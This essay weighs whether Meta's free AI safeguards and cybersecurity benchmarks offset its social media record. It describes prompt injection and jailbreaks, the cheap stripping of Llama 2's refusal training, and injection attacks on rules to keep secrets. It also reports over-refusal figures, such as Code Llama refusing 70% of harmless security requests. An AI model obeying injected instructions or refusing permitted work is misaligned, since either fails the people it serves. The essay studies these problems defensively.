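# Meta's Open AI Safety Tools and Frontier AI Framework as Evidence Against Judging Its AI by Its Social Media Record

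## The argument from Meta's platform record, and how to test it

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp and earns nearly all of its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded it as Facebook in 2004 and still leads it. Meta is also a large developer of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened a research laboratory in 2013, and in 2023 it began releasing the Llama family of large language models, the kind of system that chatbots run on. Its newer models are called Muse, as is the AI assistant it was rolling out in the autumn of 2026.

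The platform-based critique of Meta's AI is that a company that dealt carelessly with harm on Facebook and Instagram will also deal carelessly with the risks of advanced AI. Meta's work on AI safety may be evidence against this. The company gives away safety software, such as the Llama Guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In 2025 it published a framework describing when it would withhold a dangerous model, and it rewrote that framework in April 2026. How much this should persuade a sceptic depends on whether a careless company would have done the same.

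### The platform record

The older part of the record concerns privacy. A personality quiz on Facebook harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, for $5 billion over its privacy practices. In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a state judge ordered Meta on October 21, 2026 to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about how it handled their data. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, calls it the biggest fine against the company.

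The other part concerns minors. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal and Congress thousands of internal documents. On one slide, company researchers had written that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems. The resulting lawsuits reached trial in 2026, and Meta has mostly lost or settled. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March, and in August a judge added $567 million to repair the damage, for a total of $942 million according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted as a child, and the judge let the verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In August Meta also agreed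 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle the cases of nearly every US state. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of this depends on rivals accepting similar terms, and that individuals and school districts can still sue. Most recently, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during her trial, as Claims Journal reported on October 30 in *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

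Some of the legal findings against Meta may be overturned. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the states' settlement, and it says it will win its appeal against the $25 billion judgment. It has also challenged the Los Angeles verdict, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July. The jury in the privacy case rejected the charge that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Scientists still disagree about how much social media contributes to mental illness in young people, and Meta's experts testified in New Mexico that studies do not settle the question. That dispute matters less for predicting how Meta will handle AI, though, than it did in court. The company might respond to known risks from AI as it did to those from social media, and its own documents about what it knew and did then are hard to dismiss.

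### The critique and the reply

Neither side of the argument seems to have a standard written form. After the $25 billion judgment, Nidhi Hegde, who directs the American Economic Liberties Project, a nonprofit that wants tougher policy toward corporations, extended the criticism of Meta's platforms to its AI in a couple of sentences. Schuettler quotes her objection that Meta now wants people to trust Muse with everything "from their bank accounts to their medical information". Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology applied the argument to the whole industry in a 2023 talk, *The AI Dilemma*. They said that social media was society's first contact with AI, that it went badly, and that the same race for users drives the current one. The critique, reconstructed for Meta alone, has four premises.

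1. The person who ran the platforms also runs the AI effort, and his shares carry enough votes that no one can outvote him.
2. Meta earned more when people spent more time on its platforms, and it now competes for their time with AI products.
3. When its own researchers found harm, Meta kept the features that caused it and published reassuring figures.
4. Leadership, incentives and habits determine how a company treats a risk, whatever the product.

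From these the critic concludes that Meta will treat the risks of advanced AI as it treated harm to teenagers.

The strongest evidence is on habits, and much of it appears in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). By 2018 an internal report had described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". A June 2019 internal study of inappropriate contact with children found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". A 2020 presentation said that teenagers are very vulnerable to novelty and reward because the part of the brain that restrains them is still growing. A 2023 presentation noted that engagement was an especially strong factor in ranking what teenagers saw. The judge concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways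 that harm teenagers.

The judge also considered Meta's regular reports on how common rule-breaking content is and found that they did not adequately warn users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance against "its own ability to detect problems", which is not the same as how often the problems occur. Meta also writes most of the evidence about the safety of its AI models, and readers should treat that evidence with the same doubt.

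The critique is about half right about incentives. A teenager who scrolls past midnight sees more advertisements, so on Instagram the harm and the revenue came from the same act. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking fits this pattern well, and Meta's chatbots also have a troubled history with minors. A model that helps someone make a pathogen does not fit it, because Meta earns nothing from the pathogen. Preventing such misuse still requires testing and delay, and sometimes means withholding a release that developers wanted. But a company could be bad at giving up revenue from teenagers and still be tolerably good at preventing such misuse.

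Penalties have not obviously changed Meta's calculation. The states' settlement spreads its payments over ten years, so it costs Meta at most about $1.7 billion a year. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as $201 billion. New Mexico's lawyers had argued in the privacy case that Meta would change only if its share price fell. After the judge announced the $25 billion award, the shares traded 2% higher.

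The argument's weakest step is the inference from one product to another. Google is a leading AI developer, and it owns YouTube, which lost the Los Angeles case alongside Meta. Anyone who thinks that harm on a platform predicts careless AI should expect careless AI from Google too, or name something in Meta's conduct that Google's lacks. The New Mexico court wrote that Meta shares responsibility with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The internal documents may make Meta's case worse than the others. But nobody has measured how often carelessness in one division of a firm turns up in another. The platform record seems to deserve some weight, but how much is a matter of judgement.

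A reply to the critique could be that Meta's AI safety work is done by different people than its social media work, and that they study different harms with different methods. They also began publishing tools and tests before any law required it, the argument would continue. On this view, Meta's AI should be judged on that work, and Instagram's history is mostly irrelevant. Meta seems never to have made this argument itself, though it has supplied the material for it. Zuckerberg came closest in his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he argued that openly released models should be safer because many outsiders can examine them. His argument is about open software in general and would apply equally to any company.

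Meta has a reason to leave the reply to others. If it called its AI safety work separate from and better than its social media safety work, it would be conceding that the latter is worse, and it makes no such concession. It responded to New Mexico's $567 million order by saying it remains "confident in our record of protecting teens online", as WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports.

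### Three hypotheses

The critique and the reply are both too simple to cover the possibilities, since a company can take care over some things and neglect others. Three hypotheses seem worth keeping apart:

- *One careless practice.* Meta treats AI risk as it treated risk on the platforms. Its safety work is mostly for show, and it gives way whenever it gets in the way of a product.
- *A separate and careful practice.* The AI teams look for serious harms and act on what they find, even when this is expensive and nobody outside would have noticed the failure.
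- *Selective care.* Meta takes care where care is cheap, or where regulators are watching the harm in question, and neglects the rest.

Meta's settlement with the states is an example of selective care. Just over a week into a trial, Meta accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. and an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Endless scroll, which Meta's own staff had flagged eight years earlier, remains. Bansal and Hendrix cite Jennifer King, a privacy scholar at Stanford, on its absence from the terms. If Meta treats AI the same way, its work should be thorough on biological and cyber weapons, which governments ask about, and much thinner on harms that officials don't ask about.

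### When a fact counts as counterevidence

A fact counts against the platform-based critique only if a careful developer would be more likely to produce it than a careless one. It is not enough that the fact fits with carefulness, because nearly everything that a company chooses to publish does. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a piece of evidence *E*,

$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid E)}{P(\text{careless}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{careless})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{careful})}{P(E\mid\text{careless})}$$

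The left side is the odds after one learns of *E*. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, which take the platform record into account. The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however impressive it looks.

Some invented numbers show how much the ratio matters. Suppose someone judges from Instagram's history that there is a 20% probability that Meta is careful about AI, or odds of 1 to 4. Meta then releases a free safety tool. Say that 90% of careful firms and 70% of careless ones would do this, since the tool costs little and helps the firm's reputation. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and the probability rises to 24%. Now suppose instead that Meta withholds a valuable model because of its risks, which 50% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones would do. The ratio is 5, and the probability rises from 20% to 56%.

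The same calculation applies to a company that has released no free tool. With these numbers, 10% of careful firms and 30% of careless firms release none, so the probability that such a company is careful would drop from 20% to about 8%. Lacking an easy safety measure therefore lowers this probability more than having one raises it.

A selectively careful firm would gladly release the tool (say with probability 0.9 again), and it might withhold the model if regulators cared about the danger (say 0.2). The table gives selective care half of the probability and divides the other half between the careful and careless hypotheses, still at odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers are invented.

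| Hypothesis | Before | After a free tool | After a costly withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careless practice | 40% | 34% | 21% |
| A separate and careful practice | 10% | 11% | 26% |
| Selective care | 50% | 55% | 53% |

The withholding is good evidence against the hypothesis that Meta is generally careless, but almost no evidence against the hypothesis that it is selectively careful. Distinguishing selective care from genuine care requires cases where being careful cost Meta money and no regulator was looking, which are inherently hard for outsiders to find.

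When combining many small items, the correct calculation uses the probability of each item given the items already counted. Simply multiplying the ratios for seven free tools, at 1.29 each, would give 5.8, which is more than the costly withholding. But the seven tools may all come from one decision to start a safety programme. Once a firm has released the first tool, a second is likely from either kind of firm, with a probability of perhaps 0.95 for a careful firm and 0.9 for a careless one, a ratio of only 1.06. Similarly, a tool, the paper about it and the blog post announcing both are close to a single piece of evidence.

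### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that do not bind the speaker. In a 2010 newspaper article, which New Mexico's lawyers put before the jury, Zuckerberg told Facebook's users, "You have control over how your information is shared." He gave up nothing by saying so, and few readers could have checked it at the time. Sixteen years later, the judge found that Facebook's promise of control had been false.

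A costly signal is an action from which observers can infer what kind of actor took it, because the wrong kind would lose too much by taking it. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer ability from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that able students find it easier to earn. A signal of Meta's carefulness would therefore have to hurt a careless firm more than a careful one. Withholding a dangerous model does this, because the careful firm counts the harm it prevents as a gain while the careless firm sees only lost users. An observer would learn little about a firm with Meta's revenue from a $10 million safety laboratory, since either type of firm could easily afford one.

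A published promise falls somewhere between the two. The company gives up little by publishing it, but gives up a lot when a model meets the condition for being held back, unless the company has changed the condition by then.

### Open weights

A language model consists largely of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let people use the models remotely. The developer can then watch for abuse, add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. When the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer has no such control over the copies.

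Meta learned early that it has little control over a model once its weights are released. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the first Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Users can also alter the models they download. Later that year Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish stripped most of the refusal training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Open weights benefit outsiders, who can study a model closely, adapt it, and run it without sending private data to anyone. But a mistake in released weights is permanent because no court order could bring them back, whereas Meta can comply within months with an order to block Instagram at midnight.

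For that reason, the decision to open a model or keep it closed ought to be the best place to look for a costly signal. Meta, which made its name in AI by giving models away, has had to make that decision repeatedly. One large difficulty is that a company may also keep a model closed to sell access to it or to stop rivals from copying it. Suppose a third of firms, careful and careless alike, would do so for these commercial reasons alone. In the invented example, the chance of withholding then rises to 0.67 for a careful firm and 0.4 for a careless one, and the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7.

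## Llama Guard and the other Purple Llama safeguards

Meta announced Purple Llama on December 7, 2023, less than five months after releasing the weights of Llama 2. Purple Llama is a collection of free safety software for people who build products on language models. Its first two parts were CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cybersecurity risk, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies a chatbot's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The name comes from security exercises in which a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. A purple team does both, and according to Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), developers of generative AI need to do the same.

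The licences are fairly generous. Meta released the benchmarks, and later a code filter called Code Shield, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The safeguard models come under Meta's own Llama licences, which allow commercial use, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for permission.

### How Llama Guard works

Developers already had moderation tools in 2023, including free services from OpenAI and Google. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explained why these suited chatbots badly. Each tool enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not retrain it because it was available only as an online service. None distinguished between moderating a user's question and moderating a chatbot's answer. To address these problems, the team turned a language model into a classifier.

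Meta's researchers built Llama Guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of three sizes, mainly because it was cheap and easy to run. They took the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and an internal Llama model wrote answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each message and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. The researchers trained the model on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs and kept the rest for testing.

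The policy has six categories of unsafe content. Criminal planning accounts for most of the unsafe prompts, with 3,915, followed by violence and hate with 1,750 and regulated or controlled substances with 566. Sexual content has 283, guns and illegal weapons (which include biological and chemical weapons) has 166, and suicide and self-harm has 89. The quarter of the data used for testing therefore had only about two dozen prompts on suicide and self-harm, too few to measure performance on that subject with much confidence.

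To check a message, a developer's software sends Llama Guard a prompt with four parts:

1. an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
2. the policy, as a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what each one allows and forbids;
3. the conversation;
4. the format in which to answer.

Llama Guard then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for the third category.

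The same output also yields a score. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens here, so a developer can read the score from the first one. For a prompt *x*,

$$s(x)=P(\text{first token}=\text{unsafe}\mid x)$$

The developer picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. A low threshold catches more harmful content and raises more false alarms.

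In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard runs twice on this conversation, with instructions to assess first the user and then the chatbot. The correct output for the user is "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks no rule in the policy. The correct output for the chatbot is "unsafe" and O3, the example's code for criminal planning. If the second run gave "unsafe" a hypothetical probability of 0.8, a developer with a threshold of 0.5 would block the reply, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through.

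A developer can change the policy by editing the prompt. If the developer deletes criminal planning from the list, the model should label the reply about the zoo "safe", since it violates none of the remaining categories. Inan and colleagues trained the model for this by removing categories from its training examples. In some examples they removed categories that the content did not violate and kept the label. In others they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not memorise which code went with which kind of content. A developer with an entirely different policy can write new categories into the prompt, add two to four examples of each, or train the model further.

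### The 2023 results

Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area summarizes this trade-off in one number, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the 2023 results on three datasets. ToxicChat consists of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and OpenAI's set has 1,680 prompts labeled according to OpenAI's own policy.

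| Classifier | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's big lead on Meta's own test set is not very informative. The test items came from the same source as its training data, and the same people labelled them under the same policy. Its competitors had different policies. OpenAI's service, for example, had no category for guns and illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on prompts about them.

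The other two datasets make for a fairer comparison. Llama Guard came first on ToxicChat and finished just behind OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data. Putting OpenAI's categories into the prompt raised Llama Guard's score on that data from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples of each category raised it to 0.872, ahead of OpenAI. After further training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as plain Llama 2 did after training on all of it. These are good results for a small model that Meta trained for 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors.

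The results are less good for someone who has to run the filter. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86.4% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set, and 88% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, caught 94.7% when Meta's team used it as a classifier, but only 71.7% of its flags were correct. About half of the prompts in the set are unsafe, which implies that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. If a service received 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them unsafe, a filter with the same rates would catch 864 of the unsafe messages but also flag nearly 11,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary messages are tamer than the ones in this test, but it would have to be far lower for most flags to be correct.

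Inan and colleagues disclosed other limits. All of their fine-tuning data was in English, and they did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. They also warned that a hostile message might manipulate Llama Guard itself, since it is a language model too.

### Later versions

Meta has replaced Llama Guard three times. The second version appeared in April 2024, and OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B* page describes it as an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family that does the same job as the first. Llama Guard 3 followed in July. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, it supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Its policy also covers false information about how and when to vote. In November 2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that can assess prompts containing an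 image. The paper reports strong results, but on Meta's internal benchmarks.

Meta also measured how Llama Guard 3 affected Llama 3's false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model turned down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the rate rose by between 25% and 102%, depending on whether the filter screened outputs, inputs or both. These are relative increases, so even a doubling may not matter much if the model seldom refused harmless requests without the filter, but it does give a developer a reason to switch the filter off.

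Llama Guard 4 came out on April 29, 2025 and appears to still be the newest version. It handles text and images in a single model, according to Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). That announcement gives no detection rates, but Meta published some on the model card. In Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of violating content in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless content. In other languages, it caught only 43% of violating content and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless content. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the tests are different and probably harder.

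Outside researchers have also found room for improvement in other languages. In 2025 Priyanshu Kumar, Devansh Jain and colleagues released PolyGuard, a safeguard model for 17 languages, and reported that it beat existing open and commercial classifiers by 5.5%. Like Meta in 2023, they were comparing their own model with other people's.

### Prompt attacks and insecure code

Llama Guard looks for harmful content, not for attempts to take control of the model. These attempts include jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the model's safety training, and prompt injections, in which material from someone else contains a hostile instruction. For example, an assistant summarising a web page might obey an instruction on the page to forward the user's emails.

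Purple Llama at first offered little protection against prompt injection. Simon Willison (2023), the programmer who coined the term, complained the day after the launch that Meta's material mentioned it once and described it incorrectly.

In July 2024, Meta released Prompt Guard, a filter for such attacks. It has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3, so running it on everything that goes into a model takes little computing power. The first version distinguished jailbreaks from injections, but it raised many false alarms. In 2024, Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu tested several such filters on 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, and Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of them.

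Prompt Guard 2, from April 2025, seems to have fixed much of the problem. When Meta set both versions to flag 1% of harmless texts, the old one caught 21% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the new version labels a text only as benign or malicious, without separating injections from jailbreaks. It can take in 512 tokens at once, a few hundred words, so developers have to split longer texts and scan each piece. Meta also offers a faster, slightly less accurate version for English text that is a quarter of the size.

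On the same day, Meta released LlamaFirewall for agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as editing software or handling email. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) combined three checks. The first, Prompt Guard 2, scans inputs. The second, which they call experimental, uses another language model to look for signs that someone has diverted the agent from its task. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, that model is Llama 4 Maverick, and it compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's original request. The third, Code Shield, which Meta first released in 2024, examines the code an agent writes for known security weaknesses without running it. Developers can add their own checks by writing a search pattern or a prompt.

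Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two checks on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which some data contains hostile instructions. Together, the checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%, but they also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 47.7% to 42.7%. To get the full reduction in attacks, a developer must pay to run a second large model alongside the first. In a separate test, Code Shield found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its warnings were correct.

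### Who the safeguards protect

Llama Guard and the other safeguards are separate programs, and anyone who downloads a Llama model can run it just as well without them. On its *Llama Protections* page, Meta recommends that developers check all inputs and outputs, and warns that no single guardrail prevents every risk. Because the model's weights are open, Meta can do little more than recommend these checks.

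They therefore help a developer who wants a well-behaved product. A company that builds a homework assistant on Llama can use Llama Guard to stop it from discussing drugs, and Prompt Guard to stop strangers from hijacking it. Neither tool stops someone who downloads the model to misuse it. Llama Guard's weapons category covers biological agents, but someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would leave the filter out. So the tools are nearly irrelevant to whether Meta handles catastrophic risks from open weights carefully. They are more relevant to everyday harms and to whether Meta takes its customers' safety seriously.

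### Would a careless company have released them?

Meta had a commercial reason to make Llama Guard. In 2023, a business that paid to use an OpenAI model could use OpenAI's moderation service with it for free, while a business that downloaded Llama 2 had to find its own filter. Llama Guard provided one. Meta was open about the connection when it announced Purple Llama. It mentioned more than 100 million downloads of Llama models and said it hoped that work on safety would "build trust in the developers driving this new wave of innovation". None of this makes the tools worse, but a company that cared only about the spread of Llama would probably have made them too.

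Other developers have since released similar safeguard models. Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024, and IBM released Granite Guardian later that year. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, covers 119 languages and dialects, far more than Llama Guard 3. A month later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the developer's own policy in the prompt, as Llama Guard does. Meta deserves some credit for being earlier than all of them. But free safeguard models are now ordinary among companies that publish open weights, so it would be odd to infer unusual care from releasing one.

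Llama Guard also took few resources to build. Labelling 14,000 pairs takes a team some weeks or months, and the training run was tiny by Meta's standards. The invented likelihood ratio of 1.29 for a free safety tool seems about right for the first Llama Guard, and the later versions should count as weaker evidence.

Openness is the best argument for giving the tools more weight than that. Outsiders could not check Meta's reports on harmful content by running Instagram's classifiers on their own examples, but they could test Prompt Guard that way, and Li and Liu found a serious fault within months. Meta's next version was much better at avoiding false alarms, although nothing shows that their criticism was the reason. A company that wanted to hide the weaknesses of its filters would not have published the models. Still, Meta was not risking much, because a fault in a free developer tool is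 a minor embarrassment compared with internal research on teenagers.

Others have also built on the tools. Nvidia, the chipmaker, made its own safeguard model, Aegis, by training Llama Guard further on new data. Sahana Chennabasappa, the LlamaFirewall paper's lead author, said in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* article that the tool's openness allows "community-built plugins, rules, and detectors". Amazon (2023) offered the first version of Llama Guard to its cloud customers within two weeks of the launch, and Microsoft's model catalogue lists Llama Guard 3. But adding a catalogue entry takes a host little effort, and the entry doesn't show how many businesses keep the filter switched on. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, which is better evidence that the tool is more than a public relations exercise.

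### After the move to Muse

Meta's switch from Llama to Muse is a rough test of why it built the safeguards. If they existed mainly to help Llama spread, Meta would likely neglect them once it was promoting something else. If Meta thought open models needed them, it would probably have carried them over to Muse.

Meta has not abandoned these safeguards. The developer page for Muse Spark 1.3 still links to Llama Protections under the heading "Safety", and the documentation for Prompt Guard 2 remains online. But that documentation presents the tool as a companion to Llama 3 and Llama 4 and does not mention Muse.

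Meta's new open models come without a safeguard model. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, on August 10, 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than the Llama licences. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends additional guardrails, such as having a person confirm irreversible actions, but does not name a safeguard model. The released files include a small model that speeds up text generation, but no filter. The card also describes tests of Muse Glimmer together with "those safeguards", but nothing earlier in the card identifies them. Meta's card for Llama 4 had almost the same sentence with "Purple Llama safeguards" in that place, so someone seems to have removed the name and kept the rest.

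The omission is defensible for Muse Glimmer. A person who runs a model on a laptop has little use for a program that filters their own questions, and a second model would compete for memory. (An agent that reads web pages could still use Prompt Guard, which is tiny.) The defence does not work for Muse Spark Open, a far larger model whose weights Meta released in October, because several hosting companies offer it to their customers and could use the filter. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents additional safety training as the response to the risks of open weights and does not mention a safeguard model. Safety training is part of the model, so developers cannot forget to install it, but users can remove it, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2.

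Developers can still pair the old filters with the new models, since Llama Guard can classify text from any chatbot, so the lack of new filters should lower one's estimate of Meta's care only slightly. The timing is harder to excuse. Meta released four versions of Llama Guard in the 17 months to April 2025, while it was promoting Llama, and apparently none in the next 19 months. A company that wanted safer chatbots for their own sake would probably have maintained a tool that cost so little, or at least named it in the model cards for Llama's successors.

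## CyberSecEval, Meta's tests of cybersecurity risk

CyberSecEval, the other original part of Purple Llama, is a set of tests that measure how much a language model helps attackers and how well it resists them. Meta has published four versions since December 2023, along with code for running them. Tests like these could be better evidence of care than a free filter, because the results can make the company that runs them look bad. But the results can also be falsely reassuring if the company doesn't try hard enough to find out what its model can do.

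### Insecure code and requests for help

Version 1 measured how often a model writes insecure code in response to an ordinary programming request, and how often it helps someone who openly wants to attack a computer system. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family.

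The team built the Insecure Code Detector to grade the code automatically, and it later became the core of Code Shield. It is a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Its 189 rules describe risky patterns covering 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. In C, for instance, calling the function strcpy is risky because it copies text without checking that the text fits in the space set aside for it.

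The team also used the detector to create the tests, by running it over open-source code and turning its matches into test cases. In some cases, the model under test receives the ten lines before the risky one and has to continue the code. In others, a language model converts the risky passage into a written request, and the model under test writes the program from scratch. The detector then searches the answer for risky patterns. For example, a model fails if it copies text with strcpy instead of a safer method.

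On average the models failed 30% of the time. Models that were better at programming tended to fail more often, and Bhatt and colleagues speculated that they had learned more of the bad habits in human code. The accuracy rates given above for Code Shield come from this study, in which staff checked 50 answers per language by hand. If those rates are right, 30% is too low. Of the 30 warnings per 100 answers, about 29 (96%) would be correct, and if those 29 are 79% of the insecure answers, there are about 36 insecure answers per 100.

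For the second question, the team wrote 1,000 requests for help with attacks, spread evenly over ten categories. They used a simple filter to find refusals and two of Meta's own models to judge whether the remaining answers would be useful to an attacker. The tested models complied with 53% of the requests (one passage in the paper gives 52%). Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2, perhaps because it was more capable or had received less safety training. The test measures compliance more than danger, because nobody checked whether an attacker could combine the answers into a working attack or could have found the same material with a search engine.

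### Prompt injection and false refusals

Version 2 came out on April 18, 2024, together with the first Llama 3 models. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave the same attack requests to newer models, including Llama 3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Average compliance fell from 52% to 28%, which they took as a sign that the industry was paying more attention. But the two averages cover different models, so they don't measure how much any one model improved. Llama 3 did best, but part of its lead may come from training on the requests, which Meta had had for at least four months and had recommended using to refine models.

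A model can get a perfect score on such a test by refusing everything. To catch this, the team added harmless computer security requests that sound malicious and measured how often models refused them. Several models refused fewer than 15%, but Meta's own Code Llama 70B refused 70%, which makes its refusals of real attack requests much less impressive.

The team also wrote tests of prompt injection. Each test gives the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and then an input designed to make the model break it. According to the paper's abstract, between 26% and 41% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Meta was careless in reporting this range. The paper's conclusion gives 13% to 47%, which the introduction reports for a different test, and the abstract on Meta's web page for *CYBERSECEVAL 2* gives 25% to 50%. By any of these figures, a developer could not rely on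 a model to keep a secret. In the other test, the models complied with about 35% of requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run the code it writes.

The last new test measured how well models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models received short programs and had to produce an input that triggered the flaw in each. Most of the programs were randomly generated so that no model could have memorised the answers. A full solution scored 1, and most models scored 0 on two of the test types. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

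### Project Naptime

Two months later, researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, challenged the method behind that conclusion. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the tests were unrealistically hard because Meta gave the model a program's source code and required an answer without letting it reason or try anything out. A human researcher would run the program, look at what happened and try again. Their system, Naptime, lets models do the same by giving them a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on their answers.

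The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests. The table shows where the gains came from for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the rerun.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 tries | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Naptime, 1 try | 0.71 | 0.36 |
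| Naptime, 20 tries | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Naptime, 20 tries, after a repair to the tests | – | 0.55 |

Google's headline twentyfold improvement is the increase from 0.05 to 1.00, which compares one try with many. When both methods get 20 tries, Naptime's advantage on buffer overflow is fivefold. The second column needs more correction because Glazunov and Brand had added a more sensitive way of detecting crashes, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that some of Meta's programs had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed and 20 tries for each method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 0.58.

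Even after these corrections, the rerun is strong evidence that Meta's elicitation was weak. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, and when it is weak, a capable model gets a low score that looks like safety. Meta's prompt did not include the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw, and adding one sentence saying so raised the Naptime score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

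Glazunov and Brand agreed with Meta about the models' practical abilities in 2024. They called the models' work rather basic and pointed out that these puzzles always contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. But they worried that a test like Meta's could miss a future breakthrough.

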